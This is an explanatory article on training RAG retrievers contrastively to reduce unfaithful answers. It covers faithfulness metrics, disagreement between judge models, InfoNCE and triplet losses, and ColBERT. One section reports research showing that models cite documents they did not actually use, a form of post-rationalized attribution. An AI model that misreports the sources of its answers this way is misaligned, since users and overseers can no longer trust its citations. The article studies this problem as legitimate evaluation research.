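# Contrastive retriever training as a defence against unfaithful answers in retrieval-augmented generation

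## Retrieval-augmented generation and what makes an answer unfaithful

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by fetching passages from a collection of documents and having a language model write an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), where they connected a searchable index of Wikipedia to a text-generating model. A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, which stops at some date and leaves out most private documents. With RAG, an operator can update the system by replacing the documents without changing the model, as Lewis and colleagues showed by swapping their index.

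The answers can still be wrong in ways that the documents should have prevented. A model may have the right passage in its prompt and give a different answer, or it may repeat a wrong passage exactly. One proposed defence is to train the search component on pairs of good and bad passages so that it favours the ones that support an answer. Better search does not automatically produce better answers, and following a single question through the system helps show why.

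### One question through the pipeline

Suppose an online shop uses RAG for customer support, and a customer asks, "How long do I have to return a laptop?" Three passages in the shop's document collection matter here.

- **Passage A** comes from the current returns policy and gives customers 14 days to return a laptop.
- **Passage B** comes from the laptop's warranty. It promises free repair of manufacturing faults for 24 months and does not mention returns.
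- **Passage C** comes from an older returns policy that gave customers 30 days. The shop has replaced that policy, but nobody deleted the file.

Before a user asks a question, a retrieval-augmented generation system splits its documents into passages. An encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called a vector, produces one vector for each passage. These vectors make up the index. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

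An encoder also turns the question into a vector. The *retriever* scores each passage by the inner product of its vector and the question's, and returns the *k* passages with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues trained their system with *k* set to 5 or 10. A *reranker* may then reorder this short list. It is more exact than the retriever but slower, so systems run it on a few dozen candidates rather than the whole collection. Finally, the *generator*, a language model, receives the question and the remaining passages and writes the answer.

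*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic system, without the reranker, as two functions. R(q, D) picks the top *k* passages for a question q from a collection D, and the answer is y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where F is the generator and P is the instruction prompt. F receives only the passages that R picks from D, so if *k* is 10, the passage ranked eleventh cannot affect the answer.

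Modern systems add more steps. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) varied eight stages of the pipeline, including splitting documents, rewriting the question before the search, compressing passages, and automatically checking the evidence or the answer. The laptop example needs only the retriever, the reranker and the generator.

The generator can also draw on its *parametric memory*, which is what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues saw their system switch to this memory in the middle of a sentence. When it wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, the first word depended heavily on one retrieved document, but the later words depended on it less. Given the first words, the generator also completed the title without any retrieval.

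All three laptop passages will probably score well, because A and C differ in little beyond a number and a date, and B is about the same laptop and also mentions a period of time. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this happens because developers optimise similarity scores for relevance to the question, and a relevant passage may not contain enough information to answer it.

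### Faithful answers and correct answers

An answer is *faithful* if the retrieved passages support every claim in it, even if the passages are wrong. It is *correct* if its claims are true. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same strict sense of faithfulness in *RT4CHART*, so a true statement with no support in the passages counts as a violation. They argue that anyone can then check an answer by reading the passages, and that in a business the documents are the authoritative record.

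They illustrate it with an assistant that explains a free trial. The answer correctly gives the trial's length as 14 days. It then claims that users need no identity verification, which the policy contradicts, and that the trial includes priority email support, which isn't in the policy. Either claim alone would make the whole answer unfaithful.

For the laptop question the two properties come apart as follows, if the retriever returns only one of the three passages.

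| Passage fetched | Answer | Source of the answer | Faithful? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 days | Passage A | Yes | Yes |
| A | 30 days | Parametric memory | No | No |
| B | 24 months | Warranty period misread as return period | No | No |
| B | 14 days | Parametric memory | No | Yes |
| C | 30 days | Passage C | Yes | No |

Passage A is a *supporting passage*: it contains the evidence needed to answer. A model may not use this evidence even when it is in the prompt. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gave the language model LLaMA a text stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", which had been right when its training data ended. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in three later models of 7 to 8 billion parameters,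 whose performance fell by 9.7% to 29.9% when the passages contradicted what they had learned.

Passage B is a *distracting passage*. It is on the topic but doesn't contain the answer, and it can lead the generator to give one anyway. It does harm because it is on the topic. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites earlier work in which distracting passages lowered answer quality but random ones did not, and confirms this with further measures. A passage about garden furniture, for example, would probably not make the answer to the laptop customer worse.

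If the generator has only B, the best response is *abstention*, which means saying that the passages do not contain the answer. The customer still lacks the return period, but has not been told anything unsupported. Answering from memory is tempting because the answer may happen to be right. Lewis and colleagues reported that on Natural Questions, a test set of real Google queries, their system was right in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. They counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy text from a document, which would have scored zero. Under the definition used here, most of those answers were presumably unfaithful, although a few may have followed from clues in the documents.

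Passage C is a *false passage*, one that states a wrong or outdated answer. A generator that repeats it is following the retrieved text, as the designers of RAG intended, but the customer misses the deadline. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) calls such responses "faithfully wrong". In a worse variant, which *FAITH* (2026) labels a "misleading override", the model had the right answer at first, but misleading retrieved text led it to give a wrong one.

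Some tests deliberately reward this behaviour. In NQ-Swap, which Shi and colleagues used, the test's designers replaced the correct name in a supporting document with a random one, and a model scores a point for giving the random name. A high score is evidence that a model is faithful to the document, but not that its answers are correct.

The definitions are harder to apply when A and C are retrieved together, because one passage supports "30 days" and the other contradicts it. The grader then has to choose a rule. Yu and colleagues' checker first examines the text piece by piece, giving contradiction priority over support, and then judges the claim again against all the passages at once.

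### Where a defence can act

A defence can change which passages the system fetches, which of them it keeps, or how the generator uses those it receives. Tran and colleagues, whose survey is mainly about deliberate attacks on RAG, sort defences in much the same way and add methods that trace a bad answer back to the responsible document. Retriever training belongs to the first group because it changes what the system fetches. Their survey includes training on *hard negatives* in this group. These are bad passages that look like good ones, and Passage B would be one for the laptop question.

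If neither A nor C is in the top *k*, the generator cannot state any return period faithfully, so it can only abstain or say something unsupported. Contrastive training should reduce unfaithful answers by fetching A, which makes a faithful answer possible, and by pushing B out of the list, which removes material the generator could use to invent one.

Fetching more passages is not an easy substitute. Li and colleagues built a test of 568 questions about fictitious companies, each with one correct document among others that were outdated (similar to A), misleading (similar to C) or merely on topic (similar to B). Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, answered 17.8% of the questions correctly with five documents, 10.6% with ten and none without documents. The researchers attributed the drop from five to ten documents to the additional distractors, since there was still only one correct document.

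The effects of working on the generator alone give another reason to care about the retrieved passages. Zhang and colleagues counted two kinds of error on two question-answering test sets, MuSiQue and SQuAD, using passages that conflicted with the model's memory. The model either answered from memory despite the passages or used the passages but took the wrong information from them.

| Method | Kept to memory (MuSiQue / SQuAD) | Misled by the passages (MuSiQue / SQuAD) |
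|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 13.6% / 16.4% | 5.2% / 7.1% |
| Prompts that stress the passages | 9% / 9% | 6.4% / 14.1% |
| Changed decoding | 7.3% / 9% | 14.3% / 16.4% |

Prompting gave a clear net gain on MuSiQue but made little net difference on SQuAD. Changing the decoding (how the model picks its next word) raised the sum of the two error rates on both datasets, from 18.8% to 21.6% and from 23.5% to 25.4%. Pushing the model to follow the passages seems to help only as far as the passages are reliable, and that depends on the retriever.

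But the retriever cannot stop a generator that has A in its prompt from answering from memory. Keeping C out of the prompt makes answers more correct but not more faithful, because "30 days" was already faithful to C. It is also hard to train a retriever to exclude C, because C closely resembles A.

The link between retrieval and faithfulness also appears weak in practice. Across the pipeline configurations that Levy and colleagues compared, the correlation between retrieval quality and faithfulness was −0.01. The choice of encoder mattered most for retrieval but hardly affected faithfulness, which depended more on rewriting the question and on checks around the generation step. This should lower expectations, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the question sets were small (93 for retrieval, 56 for complete answers) and the study compared ready-made components rather than training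 one retriever and holding everything else fixed. The faithfulness score also gives full marks to an answer copied from passage C, so it doesn't detect some retrieval failures.

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found faithfulness between 0.893 and 0.902 whichever retrieval strategy supplied the passages, and attributes this to a prompt that told the model to use only those passages and to flag insufficient evidence. The retriever may still matter, because the study's score penalises only claims that contradict the passages, and answers written with no passages at all scored 0.978. The invented "24 months" could pass under this score because nothing in the warranty contradicts it.

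### Contrastive training, contrastive decoding and contrastive rewards

Three lines of work on RAG use the word "contrastive", but only one of them changes the retriever. *Contrastive training* of a retriever raises the score of a chosen passage for a question and lowers the scores of others. For the laptop question, it raises A's score and lowers B's. This training happens before any customer asks a question, and it doesn't change the generator.

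*Contrastive decoding* leaves the retriever alone and changes how the generator picks each next token (a word or piece of a word). In the version by Shi and colleagues, the model scores every possible token twice, with the passage in the prompt and without it, and combines the results:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with passage − α × score without passage

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and at zero the model behaves as usual. Suppose passage A is in the prompt and the next token is either "14" or "30". In this made-up example, the model scores "14" at 2.0 and "30" at 2.5 with the passage, so it answers "30" from memory. Without the passage, the scores are 0.5 and 3.0. With α = 1, the corrected scores are 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 for "14" and 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0 for "30", so the model answers from the passage. On NQ-Swap, the method raised the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA from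 9.6% to 37.7%. The same arithmetic would promote "30" if the passage were C and the model's memory favoured "14".

Later variants are more selective. *FIDES* (2026) adjusts the correction for each token, with the strongest correction where the passage and the model's memory conflict. Li and colleagues contrast documents with one another, adding weight to the one that looks most useful for answering the question and subtracting the one that looks least useful. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 17.8% to 21.5% on their five-document test.

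A *contrastive reward* changes the generator's weights through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. Tan and colleagues compute how probable an answer is given all the documents, remove the supporting document whose absence lowers that probability the most, and base the reward on the size of the drop. Removing A would make "14 days" much less likely, so that answer would get a high reward. If the model answered "30 days" from memory, the probability would hardly change and there would be no reward. An answer drawn from an erroneous document could also be rewarded, so their preferred version multiplies the reward by a correctness score that is zero for wrong answers.

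The retriever remains just as important. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested the simple form of contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions with and without the retrieved text, on questions about images. This method beat most earlier decoding methods when the retrieved text was good, but its performance dropped significantly as retrieval quality fell.

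## How unfaithful answers are counted

To show that retriever training reduces unfaithful answers, researchers have to count them. Checking every answer against the retrieved passages by hand is slow, so studies now commonly use a *judge model*, a language model that grades the answers. The counts depend heavily on which judge the researchers choose and what they ask it to count.

### From claims to a score

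Grading usually begins by splitting the answer into claims, each stating one thing a reader could check. "You have 14 days to return a laptop, and returns are free" contains two claims. In Yu and colleagues' checker, a language model splits the answer one sentence at a time and keeps negations, quantities and dates, since losing a "not" can change whether the passages support the claim. The model receives only the answer, so the passages can't influence how it words the claims.

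The judge then decides whether the passages entail each claim, meaning the claim must be true if the passages are. Yu and colleagues use three labels: entailed, contradicted, and baseless (neither supported nor contradicted). If the shop's system fetched only passage A, the current returns policy, "14 days" is entailed, "30 days" is contradicted, and "returns are free" is baseless unless the policy mentions it.

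Researchers turn these labels into a number in two common ways. *HalluScan* (2026) gives each answer a score:

faithfulness = claims the judge marks as supported ÷ all claims in the answer

Its prompt also lets the judge use general knowledge, so a true claim that the passages don't support could pass. Yu and colleagues are stricter and flag the whole answer if a single claim is contradicted or baseless. The share of flagged answers is the *unfaithful answer rate*.

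One of the two measures can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose a shop tests an old and a new retriever on the same four questions, and every answer contains five claims.

| Retriever | Unsupported claims in each answer | Supported claims | Unfaithful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| New | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The new retriever has a lower share of supported claims but a higher share of fully supported answers. The second measure probably matters more to a customer who acts on one answer, because a single invented return period is enough to lose the refund. But it counts a small slip the same as a complete invention, and it penalises long answers, which have more chances to go wrong. The share of supported claims can hide a serious error among accurate claims. If the prompt contains only the warranty, an answer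 that just says "You have 24 months to return it" scores zero, but adding four accurate sentences copied from the warranty raises the score to 80%.

### How far judges disagree

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had three judges grade the same answers. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people marked the unsupported words. A detector flagged 916 of its 2,700 test answers as containing unsupported content. They split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and a verifier model estimated the probability that the source supported each one. They sent the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 for repair.

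They tried three repairs: deleting the claim, replacing it with source text, and rewriting it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system used a simpler repair instead. This gave four versions of each answer, including the original. Three judges from different model families graded all four with the same prompt, and an answer counted as hallucinatory if the judge marked at least one unsupported stretch of text.

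| Judge | Original answers | After rewriting | Reduction, in points (95% interval) | Reduction from deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 65.2% | 28.38 (25.22 to 31.55) | 39.19 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 70.5% | 20.85 (17.90 to 23.80) | 26.09 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 97.7% | 1.53 (0.55 to 2.51) | 4.26 |

The intervals for rewriting don't overlap, but they cover only the uncertainty from having 916 answers, not the uncertainty from the choice of judge, which is evidently larger. Gemma flagged almost everything, so its rate could fall only a little. Counting by answer makes this worse, because fixing three of an answer's four marked stretches doesn't change the rate.

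All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, with deletion first and rewriting last, although the gap between replacement and rewriting was not significant for Llama. Mulakkayala and colleagues conclude that the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. That seems right for their data, but judges can also disagree on whether there is a difference. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judges looked for hallucinations in 200 responses from each of two small models acting as a dental hygiene coach. The hallucination rates they reported ranged from 3.5% to 39%. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged one model 17.5 points more often than the other (interval 9.0 to 26.5), while the other four judges found gaps of 1.0 to 3.5 points, with intervals that included zero. The study had no expert labels, so it could not determine whether GPT-6.1 Sol was catching real errors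 or flagging too many responses.

Judges do much better when they grade short answers for correctness. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview graded answers to up to 200 trivia questions, and all three agreed on 97.73% of them. Matching a short answer to a known one is probably easier than checking every claim against several passages, so a judge that grades correctness well still needs a separate test on faithfulness.

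### Missing labels in RAGTruth

To check the judges, Mulakkayala and colleagues compared their labels with RAGTruth's human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.317 for Qwen, 0.203 for Llama and 0.029 for Gemma. The annotators had marked 176 of the 916 answers as clean. Qwen also labelled only 25.6% of these as clean, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%.

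The human labels are incomplete. When annotators rechecked 408 of RAGTruth's examples to produce RAGTruth++, the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865. A checker that correctly flags an unlabelled hallucination loses points for a false alarm.

Yu and colleagues extended the correction to 2,675 answers. A language model picked out the 1,546 cases where its label differed from the original, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. They left the remaining cases unchanged after finding that over 98% of the original labels in a sample of 70 were right. They report 1.68 times more hallucination cases than in the original labels. It would have been better for a separate group to do the relabelling, since the team also used the new labels to evaluate its own checker.

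*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found a similar problem in two collections of summaries. Where a model's verdict conflicted with the original label, human adjudicators favoured the hallucination verdict in 34 of 41 cases (83%) from one collection and 73 of 100 from the other.

Some of the judges' apparent false alarms in the repair study were therefore probably real errors that the annotators had missed. This hardly makes Gemma a more reliable judge, because it would have flagged nearly any answer.

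The choice of labels can change which judge scores better. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 throughout their checker, its F1 score rose from 0.776 to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ but fell from 0.845 to 0.795 on their own relabelled set. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinated answers that the checker catches.

### High scores for unhelpful answers

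Even a perfect judge would give a misleading score if it counted the wrong thing. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compared five ways of choosing ten passages for each of 250 questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers from the same prompt, so only the passages varied. The strategies were:

- dense search, which compares vectors;
- hybrid search, which adds keyword matching;
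- reranking of 30 candidates from dense search;
- multi-query search, which also searches with rephrased versions of the question;
- diverse selection, which avoids passages that resemble those already chosen.

In the table, precision is the share of fetched passages that are relevant, recall is how much of the needed evidence they contain, and relevancy is how directly the answer addresses the question. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

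| Strategy | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.809 [0.766, 0.846] | 0.887 [0.856, 0.921] | 0.897 [0.875, 0.918] | 0.695 [0.661, 0.726] |
| Hybrid | 0.817 [0.782, 0.853] | 0.874 [0.839, 0.907] | 0.893 [0.870, 0.914] | 0.696 [0.664, 0.731] |
| Reranking | 0.852 [0.818, 0.885] | 0.852 [0.814, 0.889] | 0.902 [0.879, 0.922] | 0.701 [0.669, 0.737] |
| Multi-query | 0.671 [0.630, 0.709] | 0.839 [0.804, 0.877] | 0.897 [0.876, 0.917] | 0.680 [0.647, 0.714] |
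| Diverse | 0.824 [0.788, 0.859] | 0.775 [0.728, 0.813] | 0.893 [0.871, 0.913] | 0.658 [0.620, 0.692] |
| No passages | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.978 [0.965, 0.990] | 0.287 [0.246, 0.329] |

Precision varied by 18 points across the five strategies, but faithfulness varied by less than one. The faithfulness score of 0.978 for answers written without passages is an artefact, because DeepEval, the software that computed the scores, penalises only contradictions, and there were no passages to contradict. A score that counted only supported claims would have been close to zero, since no claim had a passage to support it. The study also used GPT-4o-mini both to write the answers and to judge them.

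Counting baseless claims as errors closes this loophole, but a model can still get an unfaithful answer rate of zero by replying "I don't know" to every question, since it then never makes an unsupported claim. Deletion did best in the repair study for a related reason, as it kept only 64.3% of the original text, while rewriting kept 80.1%. The researchers did not measure whether the remaining answers were still useful.

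Developers can get part of this effect by changing the prompt alone. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted made-up facts into Balzac's novels and questioned four models about them, with and without an instruction to admit when the text lacked the answer. For ChatGPT-5-mini, the instruction raised faithfulness (here, avoiding fabrication) from 74.1% to 89.8%, but lowered the share of facts in the text that the model found from 96.4% to 90.3%. With the longest texts the model could accept, the instruction lowered that share from 89% to 72%. Deepseek-v3.2-chat gained 4.5 points of faithfulness and lost only 0.7 points on finding facts, so the loss varies a lot between models.

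Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, designed a test called PFaithBench that a model can't pass by always abstaining. Each question comes with two contexts. One contains enough information to answer it, and the other is nearly the same text with the key information removed, made vague or replaced. For the laptop question, the pair could be passage A and a copy that says "within the return period" instead of "within 14 days". The model should answer from the first and abstain on the second.

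The benchmark has 3,344 such pairs, drawn from existing question sets. A judge model sorts each response into correct, wrong or "I don't know", which gives three main measures:

- Over-answering is the share of insufficient contexts on which the model answers anyway.
- Over-abstention is the share of sufficient contexts on which it abstains.
- Strict accuracy is the share of pairs on which it answers correctly from the sufficient context and abstains on the insufficient one.

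A model that always abstains has no over-answering but 100% over-abstention. Its strict accuracy is zero, as is that of a model that always answers.

Of the 39 models tested, 35 over-answered substantially more than they over-abstained. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct was an exception. It abstained correctly on 87.8% of insufficient contexts, the highest rate of any model, but it also abstained on 48.4% of sufficient ones, and its strict accuracy was 32.4%. Qwen3.5-9B in reasoning mode had the highest strict accuracy, 64.4%. It answered 78.4% of sufficient contexts correctly and abstained on 82.7% of insufficient ones, so the separate figures make it look more reliable than strict accuracy, the paired figure, does.

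### Passages that support a claim but were not used

A passage can support a claim even if the model wrote the claim from memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. This definition of "faithful" is stricter than the one used for whole answers, which requires only support.

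The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to write cited answers. The model first answered a question from five documents. The researchers then took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added the phrase to the end of a different document, and ran the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, it was probably matching words rather than reporting where the information came from. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

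These percentages are the basis of the claim, repeated in *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) and elsewhere, that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. The figure is the highest of three conditions for one model, and it covers only cases where the second answer repeated the phrase. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reports a similar test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which counted every case and added a control without the planted phrase. With relevant but uncited passages, the rate was 9.1% to 14.8% on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The model, the choice of phrase and the counting rule all differ from the original test, so it's hard to say which explains the drop.

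Retriever training can therefore lower the unfaithful answer rate without changing any answer. Suppose the old retriever fetches the warranty and the generator answers "14 days" from memory, which is unfaithful. The new retriever fetches the returns policy, and the generator again answers "14 days" from memory, but the answer now counts as faithful. The customer can at least check it, but the passage did not correct the generator. Jain and Vedam's method could help to distinguish answers that depend on the passage from those that don't. They remove a passage, replace it with a related one that lacks the evidence, or duplicate it, and then see what changes. If the generator still answers "14 days" after the returns policy is removed, it probably did not need that passage.

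### Comparing answers before and after retriever training

A fair comparison has to keep the generator, its prompt and the questions the same. The effect of better retrieval on unsupported answers depends on the generator. Suppose training raises the share of questions with sufficient passages from 60% to 80%, and the over-answering rates from PFaithBench carry over. Qwen3.5-9B in reasoning mode answers 17.3% of questions with insufficient contexts, so its unsupported answers to such questions would fall from 6.9% to 3.5% of all questions. Qwen3.6-27B in reasoning mode answers 56.6% of them, so its unsupported answers would fall from 22.6% to 11.3%. If researchers changed the generator along with the retriever, the difference between generators could easily hide the effect of the training or be mistaken for it.

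Several judges, preferably from different model families and not including the generator, should grade both sets of answers. Each judge's results should appear separately, since an average of 28.38 and 1.53 points would be far from both. A sample labelled by people would help show which judge is more accurate, if the annotators look for baseless claims as carefully as for contradictions.

Papers should report accuracy and abstention rates alongside faithfulness. If unfaithful answers become rarer while abstention rises and accuracy falls, the improvement comes mostly from the generator answering less often. A retriever that finds more supporting passages should instead raise accuracy and reduce abstention.

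## How contrastive training changes what a retriever returns

Contrastive training changes the encoder that computes a retriever's vectors. The passages that developers supply as good and bad examples determine whether this change moves the current returns policy above the warranty in the results.

### From text to a ranking

An encoder splits a text into tokens and computes a vector for each one, taking the surrounding words into account. A single-vector retriever then reduces these to one vector for the whole text by averaging them or keeping only the first. *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) keeps the first and uses one encoder for questions and another for passages, a design called a *dual encoder*.

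Many retrievers scale every vector to length 1. The inner product of two vectors then equals their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when the two vectors point the same way. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this made-up example uses two. The question is (1, 0), passage A is (0.70, 0.71) and passage B is (0.75, 0.66). A's similarity to the question is 1 × 0.70 + 0 × 0.71 = 0.70, and B's is 0.75, so the retriever ranks B first.

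The system computes the passage vectors before anyone asks a question, so B's single vector has to represent laptops, manufacturing faults, free repair and a 24-month period.

### Single vectors, token vectors and joint reading

Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, keep the vector of every token. Their retriever finds, for each question token, the most similar token in the passage, and adds up these best similarities:

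score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

qᵢ is the vector of the i-th question token, and dⱼ is the vector of the j-th passage token. This operation is called MaxSim. The example below uses invented similarities for three words of the laptop question to show how MaxSim could separate A from B.

| Question word | Best match in A | Best match in B |
|---|---|---|
| "long" | "14 days", 0.8 | "24 months", 0.8 |
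| "return" | "return", 0.9 | "repair", 0.4 |
| "laptop" | "laptop", 0.9 | "laptop", 0.9 |
| Score | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Passage C, the outdated policy, would score about the same as A, because "30 days" matches "long" as well as "14 days" does.

A *cross-encoder* reads the question and one passage together and outputs a single score. It can relate every word of the question to every word of the passage, but it can't process the passage in advance. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the computation needed to score one passage grows with the length of the vector for a single-vector retriever, with the number of question tokens times the number of passage tokens for ColBERT, and with the square of the input length for a cross-encoder.

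Khattab and Zaharia measured the difference on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real questions from Bing searches. Each model reranked 1,000 passages per question on one graphics processor of the time. Each question scores 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten. MRR@10 is the average of these scores, multiplied here by 100.

| Model | MRR@10 | Time per question |
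|---|---|---|
| ColBERT | 34.9 | 61 ms |
| Cross-encoder (BERT-base), earlier training | 34.7 | 10,700 ms |
| Cross-encoder (BERT-base), trained with ColBERT's loss | 36.0 | 10,700 ms |
| Cross-encoder (BERT-large) | 36.5 | 32,900 ms |

The smaller cross-encoder takes 10.7 ms per passage, so scoring the whole collection for one question would take about 26 hours. Even on today's faster hardware, it therefore serves only as a reranker, which can't recover a passage that the first search missed. When ColBERT reranked the 1,000 passages from a keyword search, the list contained 81.4% of the relevant passages. When ColBERT searched the whole collection itself, its top 1,000 contained 96.8%.

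*Simple Linear Corrections for Compression in Late Interaction* (2026) identifies storage as ColBERT's main drawback. MS MARCO passages average about 57 tokens, so storing one vector per token takes roughly 500 million vectors, compared with 8.8 million for one per passage. ColBERTv2 compresses each vector by recording which of a set of reference vectors is nearest, plus a coarse correction. MUVERA merges a passage's vectors into one for the first search.

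Single vectors also have a limit that training may not remove. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some sets of questions and documents, single vectors must be exponentially long to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one, while sets of vectors need only polynomial size. The questions combine several conditions, each with alternatives, such as a request for a bag that is black or grey and also waterproof or padded. In the proof, each condition has its own question vector. Taking the maximum for each condition lets any one alternative satisfy it, and adding the maxima means that a failed condition lowers the total.

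They also built a shopping test, ANDOR, with 50,000 products. Multi-vector models scored 2 to 10 times as high as single-vector ones before fine-tuning and about twice as high after it. The gap remained in a model trained to produce both kinds of representation together, so a difference in training probably doesn't explain it. The evidence from an earlier test, LIMIT, was weaker. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) reported that multi-vector models did far better on it and that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a reranker, handled it easily. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite later work that closed much of the gap through fine-tuning.

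A single vector can represent the basic laptop question, but a question about returning a refurbished laptop bought abroad in a sale is closer to being too complex for one.

### The InfoNCE loss

A training example consists of a question, one good passage and at least one bad passage. The encoder computes a similarity for each passage, and a loss function turns these similarities into a number that is large when the ranking is poor. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the loss. The most common choice is *InfoNCE*:

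L = −ln p₊, where p₊ = exp(s₊/τ) ÷ Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ)

- s₊ is the similarity between the question and the good passage.
- sᵢ is the similarity between the question and passage i, and the sum runs over the good passage and all the bad ones.
- τ, the *temperature*, is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity count.
- p₊ is the probability that the formula gives the good passage. Replacing s₊ in the numerator with another passage's similarity gives that passage's probability, pᵢ, and all the probabilities add up to 1.

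The gradient gives the effect of a small change in each similarity on the loss. Writing the loss as a difference makes it easy to find:

L = −s₊/τ + ln Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to any sᵢ is exp(sᵢ/τ) ÷ (τ × the sum), which is pᵢ/τ. The first term contributes −1/τ for the good passage only. This gives:

- for the good passage, ∂L/∂s₊ = −(1 − p₊)/τ
- for each bad passage, ∂L/∂sⱼ = pⱼ/τ

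Training moves each similarity against its gradient, which raises the good passage's similarity and lowers those of the bad passages. The upward push on the good passage equals the total downward push on the bad ones, which is divided among them in proportion to their probabilities.

For the laptop question, let A be the good passage and let B and an off-topic passage about garden furniture be the bad ones, with τ = 0.1.

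| Passage | Similarity | exp(s/τ) | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.70 | 1,096.6 | 0.377 | −6.23 |
| B (bad) | 0.75 | 1,808.0 | 0.621 | +6.21 |
| Garden furniture (bad) | 0.20 | 7.4 | 0.003 | +0.03 |

The loss is −ln 0.377 = 0.977, and B receives 99.6% of the downward push. If training could change the similarities directly, a step of 0.01 times the gradient would raise A to 0.762 and lower B to 0.688, reversing their order. In practice, training changes the encoder's weights, so the vectors of other questions and passages move too.

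Without B, A's probability is already 0.993, so the loss is 0.007 and A's gradient shrinks to −0.07. The example barely changes the encoder, which still ranks the warranty above the returns policy.

The temperature determines how much training concentrates on the closest competitor. With τ = 1, the garden furniture would receive 37% of the downward push. Qu and colleagues leave the temperature out, which is the same as setting it to 1. But they don't scale their vectors to length 1, so the encoder can still produce large score differences.

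Developers can train ColBERT models with the same kind of loss. According to *A Replicability Study of XTR* (2026), they train them much like single-vector retrievers, with MaxSim as the similarity measure. Alternatively, they train the model to reproduce a cross-encoder's scores, a method called *distillation*.

### The triplet loss

The *triplet loss* compares the good passage with one bad passage at a time:

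L = max(0, s₋ − s₊ + m)

s₋ is the bad passage's similarity, and m, the *margin*, is how much higher the good passage's similarity should be. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (Vargas, Valem and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss with cosine similarity and a margin of 0.2, taking the most subjectively worded chunks of the same document as bad passages.

With that margin, the loss for B is 0.75 − 0.70 + 0.2 = 0.25. For the garden furniture passage, the loss is max(0, 0.20 − 0.70 + 0.2) = 0, so it has no effect on training.

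Whenever the triplet loss is above zero, it pushes the good passage's similarity up and the bad one's down with a gradient of size 1, however close the pair is to the margin. If B's similarity were 0.51 instead of 0.75, the triplet loss would push it down just as hard, while the InfoNCE push would drop from 6.2 to 1.3. The triplet push stops once A leads by 0.2, and the InfoNCE push becomes negligible without ever reaching zero, so an easy bad passage contributes little by itself under either loss.

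### In-batch negatives and hard negatives

Training processes questions in batches, so the bad passages for each question can include the good passages for the other questions in its batch. A batch of 512 questions gives each question 511 of these *in-batch negatives* without encoding any extra passages. Qu and colleagues also shared passages across eight processors, which gave each question 4,095 negatives and raised MRR@10 on MS MARCO from 32.39 to 33.32.

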